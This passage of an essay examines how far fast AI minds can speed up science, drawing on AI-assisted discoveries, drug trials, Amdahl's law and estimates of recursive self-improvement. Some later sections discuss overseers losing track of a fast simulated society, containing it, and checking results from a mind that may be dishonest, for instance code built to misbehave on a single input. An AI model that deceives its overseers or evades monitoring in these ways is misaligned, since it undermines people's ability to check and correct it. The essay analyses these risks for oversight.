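People did all the laboratory work, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports. Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* (2026) describes the evidence. In data from an infection experiment that other scientists had published in 2022, Anthropic's team found many small RNA molecules copied from the repeats. The team then put the repeats into *E. coli* and found small RNA molecules there too, which shows that cells can copy the repeats into RNA. Nobody has yet shown that the enzyme works, what the RNA is for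 or whether the system can edit a gene.

Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his group had been studying the same system for four years. According to The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, relaying a New York Times report, he found the enzymes in 2022, and his group identified the associated RNA more than a year before Anthropic's announcement. The group used the same published infection experiment. Mestre had uploaded drafts of his dissertation and a manuscript about the enzymes to Claude, and he worried that Anthropic had trained later models on them.

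Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, that its biology team had no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART. The last point is consistent with Mestre's account, since his work was unpublished. He said in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, a CNN report published by Scripps News, that he couldn't show that Anthropic had taken his work. He thought it more likely that the company's scientists had contributed more prior knowledge and direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests.

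The public evidence doesn't settle the dispute. Yoon and colleagues cite transcripts in which Claude identifies the repeats while reading the DNA itself, and they link this to signals inside the model that respond to repeated sequences. This is fairly good evidence about how the agent found the pattern once it was looking at the right stretch of DNA, but weaker evidence that neither the model's training nor the way people set up the search made it more likely to look there. A similar question applies to OpenAI's work on Navier–Stokes.

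If the two groups worked independently, Mestre's results make it more likely that the pattern is real and worth studying. They would also suggest that agents can find in a day what took a small group much longer, though the group did more than search. Either way, the agents were reading DNA that people had collected from nature, and no simulated organism was involved.

Outside scientists mostly found the result interesting but early. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London told CNN that most of the work comes after spotting an interesting pattern, in turning it into useful knowledge. Yuval Elani of Imperial College London doubted that robots would take over this work soon, because they are not close to doing the fiddly, one-off tasks that a good student does almost by instinct. The humanoids that can carry objects between tables are consistent with his view, since each had practised one routine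 many times.

### 381,000 crystals

Google DeepMind announced GNoME, a system for predicting new crystals, in November 2023. The idea behind its predictions is that atoms tend to settle into whichever arrangement has the least energy. To judge a candidate, GNoME compares it with the best mixture of known compounds that contains the same atoms:

ΔE = E(candidate) − E(best mixture)

If ΔE is above zero, the candidate can lower its energy by breaking up into the mixture. If it is zero or below, the candidate should be stable, at least at absolute zero, the temperature these calculations assume.

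GNoME generated many candidate crystals by swapping elements in known ones. A neural network estimated their energies, and density functional theory, which is slower but more accurate, was then used to recalculate the energies of the promising ones. Training the network on these results improved its next round of estimates. GNoME ended up with 2.2 million new crystals, including about 381,000 that it predicted to be the most stable.

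The company called this nearly 800 years' worth of knowledge. It apparently calculated how long earlier computer searches, which had added roughly 28,000 stable crystals in about a decade, would have needed to add 2.2 million. The figure therefore covers only computer searching at the older pace and leaves out the time it would take to make the crystals or find a use for them.

The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the list in 2024. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), a review of the field, reports that they found little evidence that the candidates were at once new, credible and useful. Many were small variations on known compounds, and more than 18,000 contained scarce radioactive elements, such as promethium, that hardly anyone could use. Cheetham and Seshadri also preferred to call the candidates compounds rather than materials, because they thought a material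 should have some demonstrated use.

Google DeepMind said it stood by its claims and pointed out that other scientists had independently made hundreds of the predicted crystals (736, by its paper's count). This is good evidence that the method can find real compounds, but it doesn't answer the complaint about usefulness. Those crystals are also only 0.2% of the list, and nobody has tried to make most of the rest.

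### What did the A-Lab make?

The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, tried to make crystals predicted by computer. Software chose recipes based on the chemical literature, and robots mixed the powders, heated them in furnaces and took X-ray patterns of the results. Regular layers of atoms scatter X-rays in particular directions, so each crystal produces its own set of peaks. The software compared these peaks with those expected from the target and, if they didn't match, chose another recipe to try. In November 2023, the A-Lab's researchers reported 41 new compounds from 58 targets after 17 days.

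Leeman and colleagues, chemists who checked the results by hand, concluded in 2024 that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They thought the automatic reading of the X-ray patterns was unreliable. They also argued that about two thirds of the successes were probably already known, disordered versions of the predicted crystals. For example, two similar metals might alternate in neat rows in the predicted crystal but be scattered at random over the same positions in the real one. The two arrangements can have very similar X-ray patterns.

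Heat favours the scattered arrangement. If two metals share a set of positions equally, scattering them lowers the free energy, which determines what forms at a given temperature, by

k_B · T · ln 2

for each position. (This is the same expression as the Landauer limit, because either of two metals in a position amounts to one bit of uncertainty.) In a furnace at 1,200 kelvin, the reduction comes to 0.072 electronvolts. If a quarter of the crystal's atoms are in such positions, it averages 0.018 electronvolts per atom, which is more than the typical error of 0.011 that Google DeepMind reported for GNoME's energy estimates. A calculation at absolute zero leaves this effect out entirely, so it can give the right energy for the neat crystal and still predict the wrong product.

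The A-Lab's leader, Gerbrand Ceder, replied that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do, and that people could still analyse the patterns better than the software. In the 2026 *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues acknowledged concerns about both the structures and their novelty. They now counted 40 successes among 57 targets. When they analysed the patterns again by hand, they confirmed 36 of these successes and found four inconclusive. They explained that "new" meant new to the prediction software.

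The correction therefore keeps the claim that the robots made 63% of their target compounds, but drops the claim that the compounds were necessarily new to science. The robots produced the samples in 17 days, and the correction to the published record of what they were came more than two years later.

The problem of disorder has also come up with MatterGen, a Microsoft model that designs materials. In 2025, Microsoft researchers reported that it had designed an oxide of tantalum and chromium to have a chosen stiffness. A laboratory made the oxide, and its measured stiffness was within 20% of the target. Mikkel Juelsholt later argued that the sample was a disordered compound known since 1972 and included in MatterGen's training data. If he is right, the model predicted the stiffness fairly well but didn't invent the material.

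Even with robots, labs have made far fewer crystals than computers have predicted. The A-Lab tried about 3.4 targets a day, so it would need about 310 years to try each of GNoME's 381,000 predicted crystals once. *Human and LLM Collaboration for Accelerated Materials Synthesis and Discovery*, from July 2026, reports that automation has not considerably changed how fast people discover and make materials overall. One reason is that chemists often leave details out of the recipes they publish, or don't know which details matter, so software that learns from those recipes lacks the same details.

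### Rentosertib

Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis is a disease that gradually scars the lungs. Existing drugs can slow it but don't reverse it. The company Insilico Medicine used one AI system to search biological data for a protein that a drug could block, and chose TNIK. A second system generated molecules that might block TNIK. Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026) describes both steps. Chemists made fewer than 80 of the generated molecules and tested them in the laboratory before choosing the one now called rentosertib.

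The work has taken roughly this long:

- **2019:** Insilico Medicine begins looking for a target.
- **Early 2021:** it chooses the molecule, about 18 months after it started.
- **Early 2022:** the first full safety trial in healthy people begins.
- **2023 to 2024:** patients take the drug in a phase 2a trial, a small study of safety and early signs of benefit.
- **June 2025:** *Nature Medicine* publishes the results.
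- **September 2026:** the first patient receives a dose in phase 3, the large trial that should show whether the drug works.

The phase 2a trial had 71 patients in China, divided between a placebo and three dosing plans. Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III* reports that after 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose could breathe out 98.4 millilitres more air on average than at the start, while those on the placebo could breathe out 20.3 millilitres less.

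A difference of nearly 119 millilitres would matter to patients, but only 18 of them took that dose and 17 took the placebo. The published 95% ranges were 11 to 186 millilitres for the drug and −116 to 76 for the placebo. A rough calculation from these gives a range for the difference of

119 ± 130 millilitres

so the trial doesn't rule out that the drug has no effect. It was also the best result of the three dosing plans, and the best of several noisy results tends to be partly luck. The trial was mainly designed to test safety, and some patients stopped treatment because of liver problems or diarrhoea.

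The phase 3 trial should enrol 320 patients at 47 centres, who will take the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks. Its lead investigator, Zuojun Xu, said in the company's September announcement that approval would come three to four years after the start of phase 3 if everything went well (Insilico Medicine, 2026). That would mean approval in 2029 or 2030, ten or eleven years after the search for a target began. Computers helped shorten the early work, which took 18 months, but most of the remaining time is spent giving the drug to people and waiting.

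Even a change in how patients take the drug requires new tests. In April 2026, Insilico Medicine received permission to try an inhaled version. *Insilico's Rentosertib Inhalation Solution Receives IND Clearance* (2026) describes a phase 1 trial with about 80 people. The molecule is the same, but nobody can reliably calculate how the lungs will react to it.

Other drugs found with AI show a similar pattern. In a 2024 review, Madura Jayatunga and colleagues counted 24 that had completed phase 1, of which 21 had succeeded, a better rate than usual. Ten had completed phase 2, of which four had succeeded, which is about average. The samples are small, but the difference makes sense. Phase 1 mostly tests whether a molecule is safe and behaves as expected in the body, and chemists have a lot of data for predicting that. Phase 2 also tests whether blocking the chosen protein helps against the disease,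 and there is no accurate simulation of a human being that could predict this.

### Where does the computer save the most testing?

The success rates in these fields give an idea of how much testing was left, but they are a poor way to rank the methods because they measure different things.

| Invention | Tried for real | Worked | Time for the real part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cube-solving hand | 10 attempts | 2 full solutions | minutes per attempt |
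| ESM3 proteins, first round | 88 or 96 designs | about 17 glowed | up to a week for the glow alone |
| A-Lab crystals | 57 targets | 36 confirmed | 17 days, then two years of dispute |
| Rentosertib | under 80 molecules, then one in patients | undecided | 2019 to at least 2029 |

Simulation replaces more testing in robotics than in any other field. A drone can practise millions of turns in simulation and then fly the real course. The simulator only has to be approximately right, because the drone can correct the remaining errors in flight. This works less well when a robot handles cloth, liquids or anything else that is hard to simulate.

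Protein designers have no simulator that can reliably predict whether a new protein will glow. They can manage without one when tests are cheap, because they need only a few good designs. A model that is right 19% of the time would be useless for designing bridges, but it works very well when designers can test 96 samples on a plate. It would be much less useful for a protein that could be tested only in patients.

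Density functional theory predicts the energies of crystals quite well, but chemists need to know more than energies. The calculation doesn't show how to make a crystal, and it can miss disorder in the structure. Even a crystal that has been made and correctly identified may have no use. GNoME therefore left out much of the work needed to turn a predicted crystal into a useful material.

In medicine, a good prediction about a molecule does little to reduce the largest uncertainty, which is whether the drug will help patients. Insilico Medicine's software may have found an excellent way to block TNIK, but nobody knew in 2019 whether blocking it would help people with scarred lungs, because that depends on human biology. The phase 3 trial, with 320 patients, is meant to find out.

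## How much time is saved if ideas still need real tests?

If a project still needs real tests, speeding up the mind saves far less time than the speedup factor suggests, because the slow parts soon take up nearly all of the schedule. Early development of the drug rentosertib took 18 months, out of a total that will be at least ten years. If a computer had done that part instantly, the drug would still need at least eight and a half years.

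### Amdahl's law

Computer engineers call this effect Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that extra processors speed up only those parts of a program that they can share. Let f₁, f₂ and so on be the fractions of the total time that each part of a project takes, and let s₁, s₂ and so on be how many times faster each part becomes. The speedup of the whole project is

S = 1 / (f₁/s₁ + f₂/s₂ + …)

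Suppose a team would need ten years to develop the desalinator's membrane, with 60% of the time going on thought, 25% on computing and 15% on physical tests. A mind with a speedup factor of 1,000 does the thinking in about two days, and the project takes

6/1,000 + 2.5 + 1.5 ≈ 4 years

If a project takes a team ten years, six spent thinking and four spent running tests, even an infinitely fast mind could only cut it to four years, a speedup of 2.5. A mind only ten times as fast as the team would already cut it to 4.6 years.

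If the fast mind also chooses its experiments so well that the tests take a third of the time, the project takes about three years. Most of that time is now spent on computing, so running the simulations ten times faster would cut the total to nine months.

The sum is based on the assumption that no two parts overlap and that the mind does only as much thinking as the team would have done. But the mind could do 300 years' worth of thinking in under four months, which would save time overall if it avoided more than four months of tests. People disagree about how often that would happen.

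### A year in a day

*The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, approaches the question through the Japanese cartoon *Dragon Ball Z*. In the series, two people can enter a chamber whose door stays shut for one day while a year passes inside. The chamber speeds up matter as well as people, so it works like a simulated laboratory that has perfect physics and runs 365 times faster than real time. Gwern notes that its owners could use it to age wine, or to find out in about 27 years whether a clock will run for 10,000 years.

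Gwern nevertheless expects researchers to gain little from the chamber. They can't send or receive messages for a year, so anyone who forgets a chemical or whose only hard drive fails has to wait for the door to open. Research is also social. People working alone can lose months to a mistake that a colleague elsewhere would have spotted, and a small group may talk itself into the same mistake. They also have to bring a year's food, and they come out a year older. The chamber would mainly suit people racing competitors who can carry in everything they need, such as a hedge fund's analysts or a software company's programmers.

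Gwern gives four reasons why a mind running on a computer would gain more:

1. It can stay in touch with the outside world, even if replies seem slow to arrive.
2. It doesn't have to bring its own supplies, because ordinary power stations and chip factories support it. Operators can therefore afford to run many more minds.
3. Engineers can alter or copy a program in ways that nobody can alter or copy a person.
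4. It doesn't age, so it could earn a dozen PhDs without using up its best years.

Gwern suspects that people who doubt the value of speed are picturing the chamber. That seems fair for mathematics or programming. With a new drug, the four reasons explain why a software mind avoids the drawbacks of isolation, but patients would still take as long to respond. The software mind also lacks the chamber's great advantage, because its laboratory mice don't speed up with it.

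### Kelly's case against "thinkism"

In "Thinkism", a 2008 essay on his blog The Technium, *Wired*'s founding executive editor Kevin Kelly argues against the idea that thought alone solves problems. He says "not much" would happen the day after a smarter-than-human AI appeared. No mind could work out how cells age by reading every existing paper, he argues, because the papers don't contain enough data. Physicists who were 1,000 times smarter would still learn nothing new about particles without a collider. Simulated cells could run faster than real ones, but somebody would have to check the simulation against real cells, which grow at their own pace. Kelly hopes AI will speed up discovery significantly, and objects only to the idea that results would be instant.

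If n tests have to follow one another and each lasts a time d, they take

n × d

however fast the mind is. Kelly's critics mostly argue that a better mind could reduce one or both of these numbers.

*Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (Loosemore and Goertzel, 2011) proposes that a clever experimenter might be able to replace some slow experiments with quicker ones that give the same information. Research laboratories today are short of good scientists, so it would be a strange coincidence if they were already running experiments as fast as nature allows. More scientists would presumably find faster methods. This is a good reason to expect some improvement, but it doesn't show how much. If every test on the membrane took half as long, the four-year project would still take three years and three months.

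Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares accept Amdahl's law in If Anyone Builds It's *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book. They compare research to a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the trip to 72 minutes, which happens to be the same 2.5-fold speedup as in the membrane project. But they list six ways to use thought to save on tests:

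- find the answer in data that somebody has already collected;
- invent a faster test that is about as reliable;
- run many quick, unreliable tests at once and combine the results;
- test many things in one experiment, then untangle the data;
- build a device that does the experiments faster, such as a bacterium that makes a whole set of candidate drugs;
- design something that works whichever way the test would have turned out.

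Engineers already heat materials to find out sooner how long they will last. Heat speeds up chemical damage by an amount they can calculate from the formula for reaction rates. If the reaction that ruins a membrane has an energy barrier of 0.8 electronvolts, it runs about 83 times faster at 350 kelvin than at 300, so a hot bath would do ten years' damage in 44 days. This works only if the heat doesn't also start some other reaction, so the AI mind would have to understand the chemistry well enough to rule that out.

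Yudkowsky and Soares also point to the Human Genome Project, which took 13 years instead of the planned 15 because people kept finding better methods. That is a modest gain overall, but most of the mapping took place in the last two years, when work went at more than five times its earlier average speed. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, a separate page of theirs for If Anyone Builds It, estimates that a superintelligence would probably think at 10,000 times human speed or more. For the membrane, going from 1,000 to 10,000 times human speed saves about two days, so the six methods matter much more than the extra speed.

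*Think Twice* (2013), a blogger's reply to Kelly, notes that the ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had what they needed to make a hot-air balloon, but the first one on record to carry people flew in 1783. Evidently, some inventions were delayed by the lack of an idea rather than the lack of an experiment. But people notice such cases only in hindsight, and they are likely to remember the ones in which the missing idea was simple and the test was easy.

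In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei takes a position between Kelly's and that of Kelly's critics. Amodei runs Anthropic, so he has a commercial interest in optimism, but he used to be a biologist and lists the obstacles in some detail. Processes in cells and animals take a fixed amount of time, the necessary data may not exist, chaotic systems are hard to predict, and laws limit what researchers may do to people. He still expects AI to fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years, about ten times the usual speed.

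His main reason is that a few discoveries, roughly one a year, drive most of the progress. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to see that they could use it to edit genes. He argues that they lacked the insight more than the experiments.

Amodei is very sceptical that AI could deliver 100 years of progress in one year, yet he is open to 1,000 years' worth in five to ten. These rates are similar, but the two views are consistent if each line of research takes a minimum amount of time and any number of lines can run side by side. Researchers could then run ten year-long experiments in a row in ten years, but only one in a single year. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* objected that nobody can confidently rule out ways round most of his bottlenecks. That is true, but engineers can't base a project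 plan on a workaround that nobody has found.

### A drug that takes a year to work

Drug trials are the hardest case for Kelly's critics. Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. For a simple comparison between a drug and a placebo, the number of patients needed in each group is roughly

16 × (spread / effect)²

where the spread is how much patients normally differ from one another (their standard deviation). A drug whose effect is a quarter of the spread needs about 256 patients per group. If the effect is as large as the spread, 16 are enough. A much better drug would therefore save a great deal of time on recruiting patients. It would not shorten a measurement that takes 52 weeks, like the one in rentosertib's final trial.

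Doctors can sometimes measure an early sign of benefit instead, which is a version of the faster test, but early signs can mislead. In the 1980s, many doctors gave heart patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because patients with such heartbeats died more often. In 1989, a trial showed that patients on two of these drugs had died more than twice as often as those on a placebo. Researchers didn't know enough about the heart at the time to predict that by thought alone.

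COVID vaccines show how fast a trial can go. Moderna settled on its vaccine's design two days after scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, so a faster mind could have saved at most two days on the design. Amodei puts the time to approval at nine months and thinks two months would have been enough. The trials went quickly partly because so many people were catching the disease. A trial of a vaccine against a rare infection would have taken far longer, however good the vaccine was. But the underlying mRNA method took decades to develop, and more thought might have produced it sooner.

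Amodei suggests that a drug could take about a year from start to finish, with a few tries before one succeeds. This would be several times faster than today's pace but still consistent with Kelly's claim that biological processes run at their own pace. Loosemore's coincidence argument is weaker here because drug companies must wait for patients to get better or worse, as well as for scientists to have ideas.

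### Chips that take three months to make

Cleverness can help more in chip factories. An advanced chip goes through roughly 1,000 steps, and a batch takes about three months. Suppose a new manufacturing process needs eight full batches, each based on the results of the one before. Those batches would take two years even if thinking took no time.

Loosemore used almost exactly this example when he suggested that an AI might learn the same thing from tiny, quick experiments instead of waiting for a silicon crystal to grow. Chip engineers already do something similar when they run a wafer through only the few steps they want to study. If such experiments took two weeks each and replaced six of the eight full batches, the total would fall to about nine months. Engineers can also try different settings on different wafers at the same time, and add spare circuits so that a chip works even if some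 parts fail. Doctors can't similarly give a patient ten experimental drugs in the hope that one works.

The last full batch would still take three months, because only a finished chip shows how all the steps affect one another. A new factory usually takes years to build. In Hutter's scenario, each generation of computers takes a year to manufacture, which looks plausible for an improved process in an existing factory but optimistic for anything that needs a new one.

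The two cases differ so much that a single speedup estimate for "science" would mean little. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* recommends forecasting one technology at a time. Forecasters would define the technology concretely, state what the AI can do and how fast it runs, then estimate how long the AI would need to develop it.

### Open runs in automated laboratories

Spigler proposed getting around imperfect simulations with an open run, which alternates bursts of fast simulated work with real tests. The simulated society could divide those tests among many people outside the simulation, but he warns that following its instructions may make the society harder to contain.

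In the example at the start, each cycle took one day of simulation and nine days in a real laboratory, so ten cycles took 100 days. Making the simulation ten times faster cuts the total to 91 days, while making the laboratory three times faster instead cuts it to 40. During the nine days, the mind can prepare a plan for each likely result, but it can't start the right one until the result arrives.

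Researchers are using automated laboratories to speed up real tests. The A-Lab's robots tried to make about 3.4 target crystals a day in 2023. In September 2025, researchers at MIT described CRESt, a system that combines AI models with robots. It tried more than 900 recipes for a fuel-cell catalyst and ran 3,500 tests in three months, or about ten recipes and 39 tests a day. Its developers said it was meant to assist researchers, not replace them.

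In July 2025, chemists at North Carolina State University described a system that measures a reaction every half second while the chemicals flow through a tube, instead of waiting until the reaction finishes. They reported collecting at least ten times as much data as before. This is close to what Loosemore had in mind, though people invented the method.

The largest of these experiments, which OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks announced in February 2026, used the language model GPT-5 to design more than 36,000 mixtures for making a protein outside living cells. Robots then prepared and tested the mixtures. The best one made the protein at a cost 40% below the previous record. People still handled the ingredients and improved the laboratory's procedures.

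GPT-5 tested those 36,000 mixtures in only six rounds, an average of 6,000 each. Robots had greatly increased the number of experiments, but the model could use results to change direction only five times. For a problem that needs 50 discoveries in a row, the length of a round matters more than the number of tests in it. All these laboratories also chose tests that take minutes or hours, and robots can't shorten a test that has to run for a year.

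### How easily can thought replace experiments?

Economists describe this trade with a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ. Let L be the amount of thought and K the amount of experimentation, both set to 1 at the start. A common formula for research output is

F = (a · L^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − a) · K^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

where a is the share of thought at the start. When σ is 0.5, the formula becomes

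F = 1 / (a/L + (1 − a)/K)

which is Amdahl's law again. A higher σ means that extra thought can more easily make up for missing experiments. The table shows what happens if thought starts at 60%, as in the membrane project, and then increases 1,000-fold while everything else stays the same.

| σ | Increase in research output |
|---|---|
| 0 | none |
| 0.5 | 2.5 times |
| 1 | 63 times |
| 2.58 | 440 times |

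Kelly's view corresponds to a low σ, and Yudkowsky and Soares's six methods are reasons to expect a higher one.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure σ for AI research, where an experiment usually means training a model. They used staff numbers, wages and computing costs at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, when computing became much cheaper compared with researchers. If companies responded by using far more computing per researcher, that would suggest one can replace the other. They estimated σ at 2.58.

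But AI models also grew, and researchers may learn little from an experiment much smaller than the latest model. If so, each useful experiment needed more computing over time. When Whitfill and Wu allowed for this, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The same 27 company-years of data therefore suggest that faster thought could speed up AI research either enormously or hardly at all.

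The data are also weak. Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company, in every year, used a third as much computing for research as for training. If the true ratio changed over time, both estimates could be wrong, though a constant error in the ratio would not affect the result.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, avoid choosing a value for σ. They ask whether better AI could keep speeding up AI research without any more people or chips. Their measure of ability is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They estimate that making algorithms 2.7 times as efficient adds about 6.5 points. They also estimate that algorithms have improved roughly in proportion to research effort. If each point makes research more productive by a fraction p, the process sustains itself when

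6.5 × p > 1

or when p is above about 15%. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is 9%. At that level, a 10% improvement leads to another of about 6%, then 3.4%, and the series adds up to around 24% before it dies out. Cunningham and colleagues stress that these figures are very uncertain and that p seems to be rising. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) similarly places current gains below the threshold, with newer systems probably approaching it.

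Even above the threshold, the acceleration might not last. Suppose that training a model involves two necessary processes that use equal amounts of computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Efficiency can then at most double, however much AI improves that process. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They also distinguish skill at improving algorithms from skills that matter elsewhere in the economy, since AI could improve quickly at the first without improving at the second. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) focuses on how AI takes over researchers' mental work, and leaves shortages of computing for experiments to later research.

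AI research should be one of the easier fields to speed up, because its experiments run on computers and need no patients or factories. If σ is low even in AI research, it is probably not high for membranes either.

### What has happened at Anthropic?

Anthropic has published some of the most direct evidence on how AI affects the pace of research. In September 2026, the company said that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models rated how much of the work Claude led. The company still found no sustained doubling of its research pace.

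Amdahl's law makes this less surprising. If 26% of the work took no time at all and the rest took as long as before, the speedup would be

1 / (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35

The share of work that Claude leads is only a rough guide to the share of time it saves. To double the pace this way, Claude would have to make half of the work instant.

Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Lines of code are a poor measure of progress, since a model may write 800 lines where a person would have written 100. But even if engineers produced useful code eight times as fast, the pace of research would double only if writing code had taken up 57% of the time. In surveys, Anthropic staff put their productivity gain at about fourfold, while technical workers asked by METR reported between 1.4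 and 2 times. Even a fourfold gain may not shorten the wait for a training run to finish.

The missing doubling doesn't rule out a much larger speedup later. By the same formula, research would go ten times faster if Claude could make 90% of the work instant, and 20 times faster at 95%. Most of the gain comes from automating the last few parts, so a company could automate half of its research, see only about a doubling, and then speed up sharply soon afterwards. Whether that happens depends on whether the last parts are tasks Claude hasn't learned yet or experiments that take a long time to run.

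## Could the present understand, check and build the result?

People outside the machine can use an invention only if they can understand it, check that it works and build it. Passing one test doesn't guarantee passing the others. A computer can check a proof that nobody has read, and engineers may understand a machine without having the tools to make it.

### A society too fast to follow

Hutter argues that outsiders would soon lose track of a much faster society. At first they could record what happens inside and study it in slow motion, but they would fall further behind. At a speedup factor of 52,000, which fits a thousand years into a week, one day of recording would take 142 years to watch at normal speed. Later their equipment would no longer keep up, and they could monitor only coarse statistics, such as how much heat the computers give off.

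He supports this with an argument from information theory. A society has good reasons to compress its information, and perfectly compressed information looks like random noise. Suppose 90% of the bits in a file are zeros. A compression program can use that pattern to store the file in just under half the space. When no pattern remains, the file can't get any smaller, and each bit looks as random as a coin toss.

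This shows that outsiders couldn't eavesdrop, but insiders might still be able to explain themselves, just as a zip file looks like noise until somebody opens it with the right program. Hutter accepts that insiders could slow down and give outsiders information at a pace humans can absorb. He thinks this would work only for a while, because a human brain has a fixed capacity. Slow-motion replay might be enough if intelligence has an upper limit and humans are not far below it, but he considers that unlikely.

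Hutter asks whether outsiders could follow the whole society. The operators of a fast-forward machine need to follow much less, since they want the battery the society invents and can ignore its politics.

### Writing for slow readers

At 240 words a minute, a person who reads for eight hours a day, 250 days a year, gets through about 29 million words. If 1,000 minds worked for 1,000 subjective years and each wrote one 5,000-word paper a year, they would produce a million papers, or five billion words. It would take 174 people to read that in a year. Technical papers take longer, but at a tenth of the speed, 1,740 people could still read them all in a year.

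The papers' dependence on one another is a worse problem than their number. If a paper from year 900 depends on most of the earlier ones, extra readers don't help, because somebody has to learn the background first. At the slower speed, one person could read about 23,000 papers in a 40-year career, or 2.3% of the total.

Insiders could avoid much of this by writing textbooks. A physics student learns in a few years what physicists took more than three centuries to work out, because the textbook leaves out the failed ideas. But then readers depend on the insiders' choice of what to include. Hutter mentions the opposite extreme, a library of all possible books, which contains no information because the address of each book would have to be as long as the book itself.

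People can also use things they don't understand. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before John Vane explained in 1971 how it works. Not understanding how something works matters most when it goes wrong, or when a builder has to replace a part without knowing what it was for.

### What does it cost to check a result?

The operators should be able to check everything the mind claims, since it may be mistaken or dishonest. How much work this takes depends greatly on the kind of result.

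| Result | Example | What the check took |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | Riemann hypothesis, 17 million lines | less than a day on a computer |
| Program | seL4, the core of an operating system, about 9,000 lines | roughly 20 person-years to prove it correct |
| Machine | Babbage's Difference Engine No. 2, without its printer | six years and just under £300,000, including construction |
| Drug | rentosertib, final trial only | 320 patients, 52 weeks each |

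A proof is easy to check in Lean, and as long as the kernel works properly, the result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof.

As with Yang–Mills theory, people still have to make sure that the theorem is the one they wanted. Fermat's last theorem, for example, says that no positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is greater than 2. If somebody formalises it and forgets the word "positive", then

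0³ + 1³ = 1³

is a valid disproof, and Lean will accept it. A mathematician would notice this mistake quickly, because the statement is so short. In general, people have to read the statement and every definition it relies on, but can leave the proof itself to the computer.

Most of the work on seL4 went into writing the proof, and a computer can recheck the finished proof fairly quickly. An accelerated mind could therefore send each program with a proof attached, an idea that George Necula and Peter Lee developed in the 1990s as proof-carrying code. Tests alone are weak protection against a dishonest author. A program could be written to misbehave on just one 64-bit number, and trying every 64-bit number at a billion a second would take 585 years.

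A proof that a program is correct shows only that the program meets its specification, and the specification may be incomplete. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. Somebody has to add that the output must contain the same items as the input, and perhaps that the program must not send those items to anyone else.

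Nobody can write a complete specification for a drug, because nobody has a complete description of the human body. Even a large trial can miss a harmful side effect. If the effect strikes a fraction p of patients, the chance that n patients all escape it is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a side effect affects a fraction p of people, the chance of seeing no cases among n patients falls below 5% only when p is more than about 3/n. If half of the 320 patients in the rentosertib trial take the drug and none has a particular side effect, that would show only that it probably affects fewer than 2% of people. A side effect that takes ten years to appear would not show up in a 52-week trial.

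### Babbage's calculating engine

Charles Babbage designed Difference Engine No. 2 between 1847 and 1849 to calculate and print mathematical tables. The British government showed no interest, and he never built it. In May 1985, Allan Bromley of the University of Sydney proposed that London's Science Museum build the engine in time for Babbage's 200th birthday in 1991.

Bromley had already spent years deciphering the designs. Times Higher Education's *The building of a time machine* describes Babbage's papers as cryptic and fragmentary, with few written explanations of the complex mechanisms in the drawings. The drawings also contained mistakes. Doron Swade, who led the project, reports in *Redeeming Charles Babbage's Mechanical Computer* (1993) that the mechanism for carrying digits, as in 99 + 1 = 100, could not work as drawn because the wheels turned the wrong way. The team wondered whether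 Babbage had planted errors to foil industrial spies, but thought oversights were more likely. Bromley understood what Babbage was trying to achieve, so he was able to solve the problem by reversing the parts as if in a mirror.

The 20 main drawings also left out the materials, the manufacturing methods and how precise each part had to be. Engineers spent about six months producing 50 new drawings for the 4,000 parts of the calculating section. The team had the parts made on modern machines, to a precision that Victorian craftsmen could have achieved, but still had to adjust them by hand. After assembly, the engine kept jamming for months. It completed its first full calculation on 29 November 1991, less than a month before the birthday. The Computer History Museum's *A Modern Sequel* puts the whole project at 17 years, because the team didn't finish the printer until 2002.

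Babbage had made the engine easy to check. He boasted that it would jam rather than give a wrong answer. It also calculated each value from the one before, so a correct final value was good evidence that the rest were correct. We could ask an accelerated mind to design machines whose failures are just as easy to detect.

The comparison is too favourable to the fast-forward proposal in one respect, because the museum had better tools than Babbage, while people who receive a design from an accelerated mind may lack the tools it requires. Engineers in 1900 could not have made a modern processor even from perfect drawings. They had neither pure enough silicon nor machines that could print such small features, and they would have needed other new machines to make either. The mind could send instructions for the whole series of tools, but people would still have to build them one after another.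 Operators who want results quickly should ask for designs that use parts and machines already on sale.

### Seven laboratories and a laser

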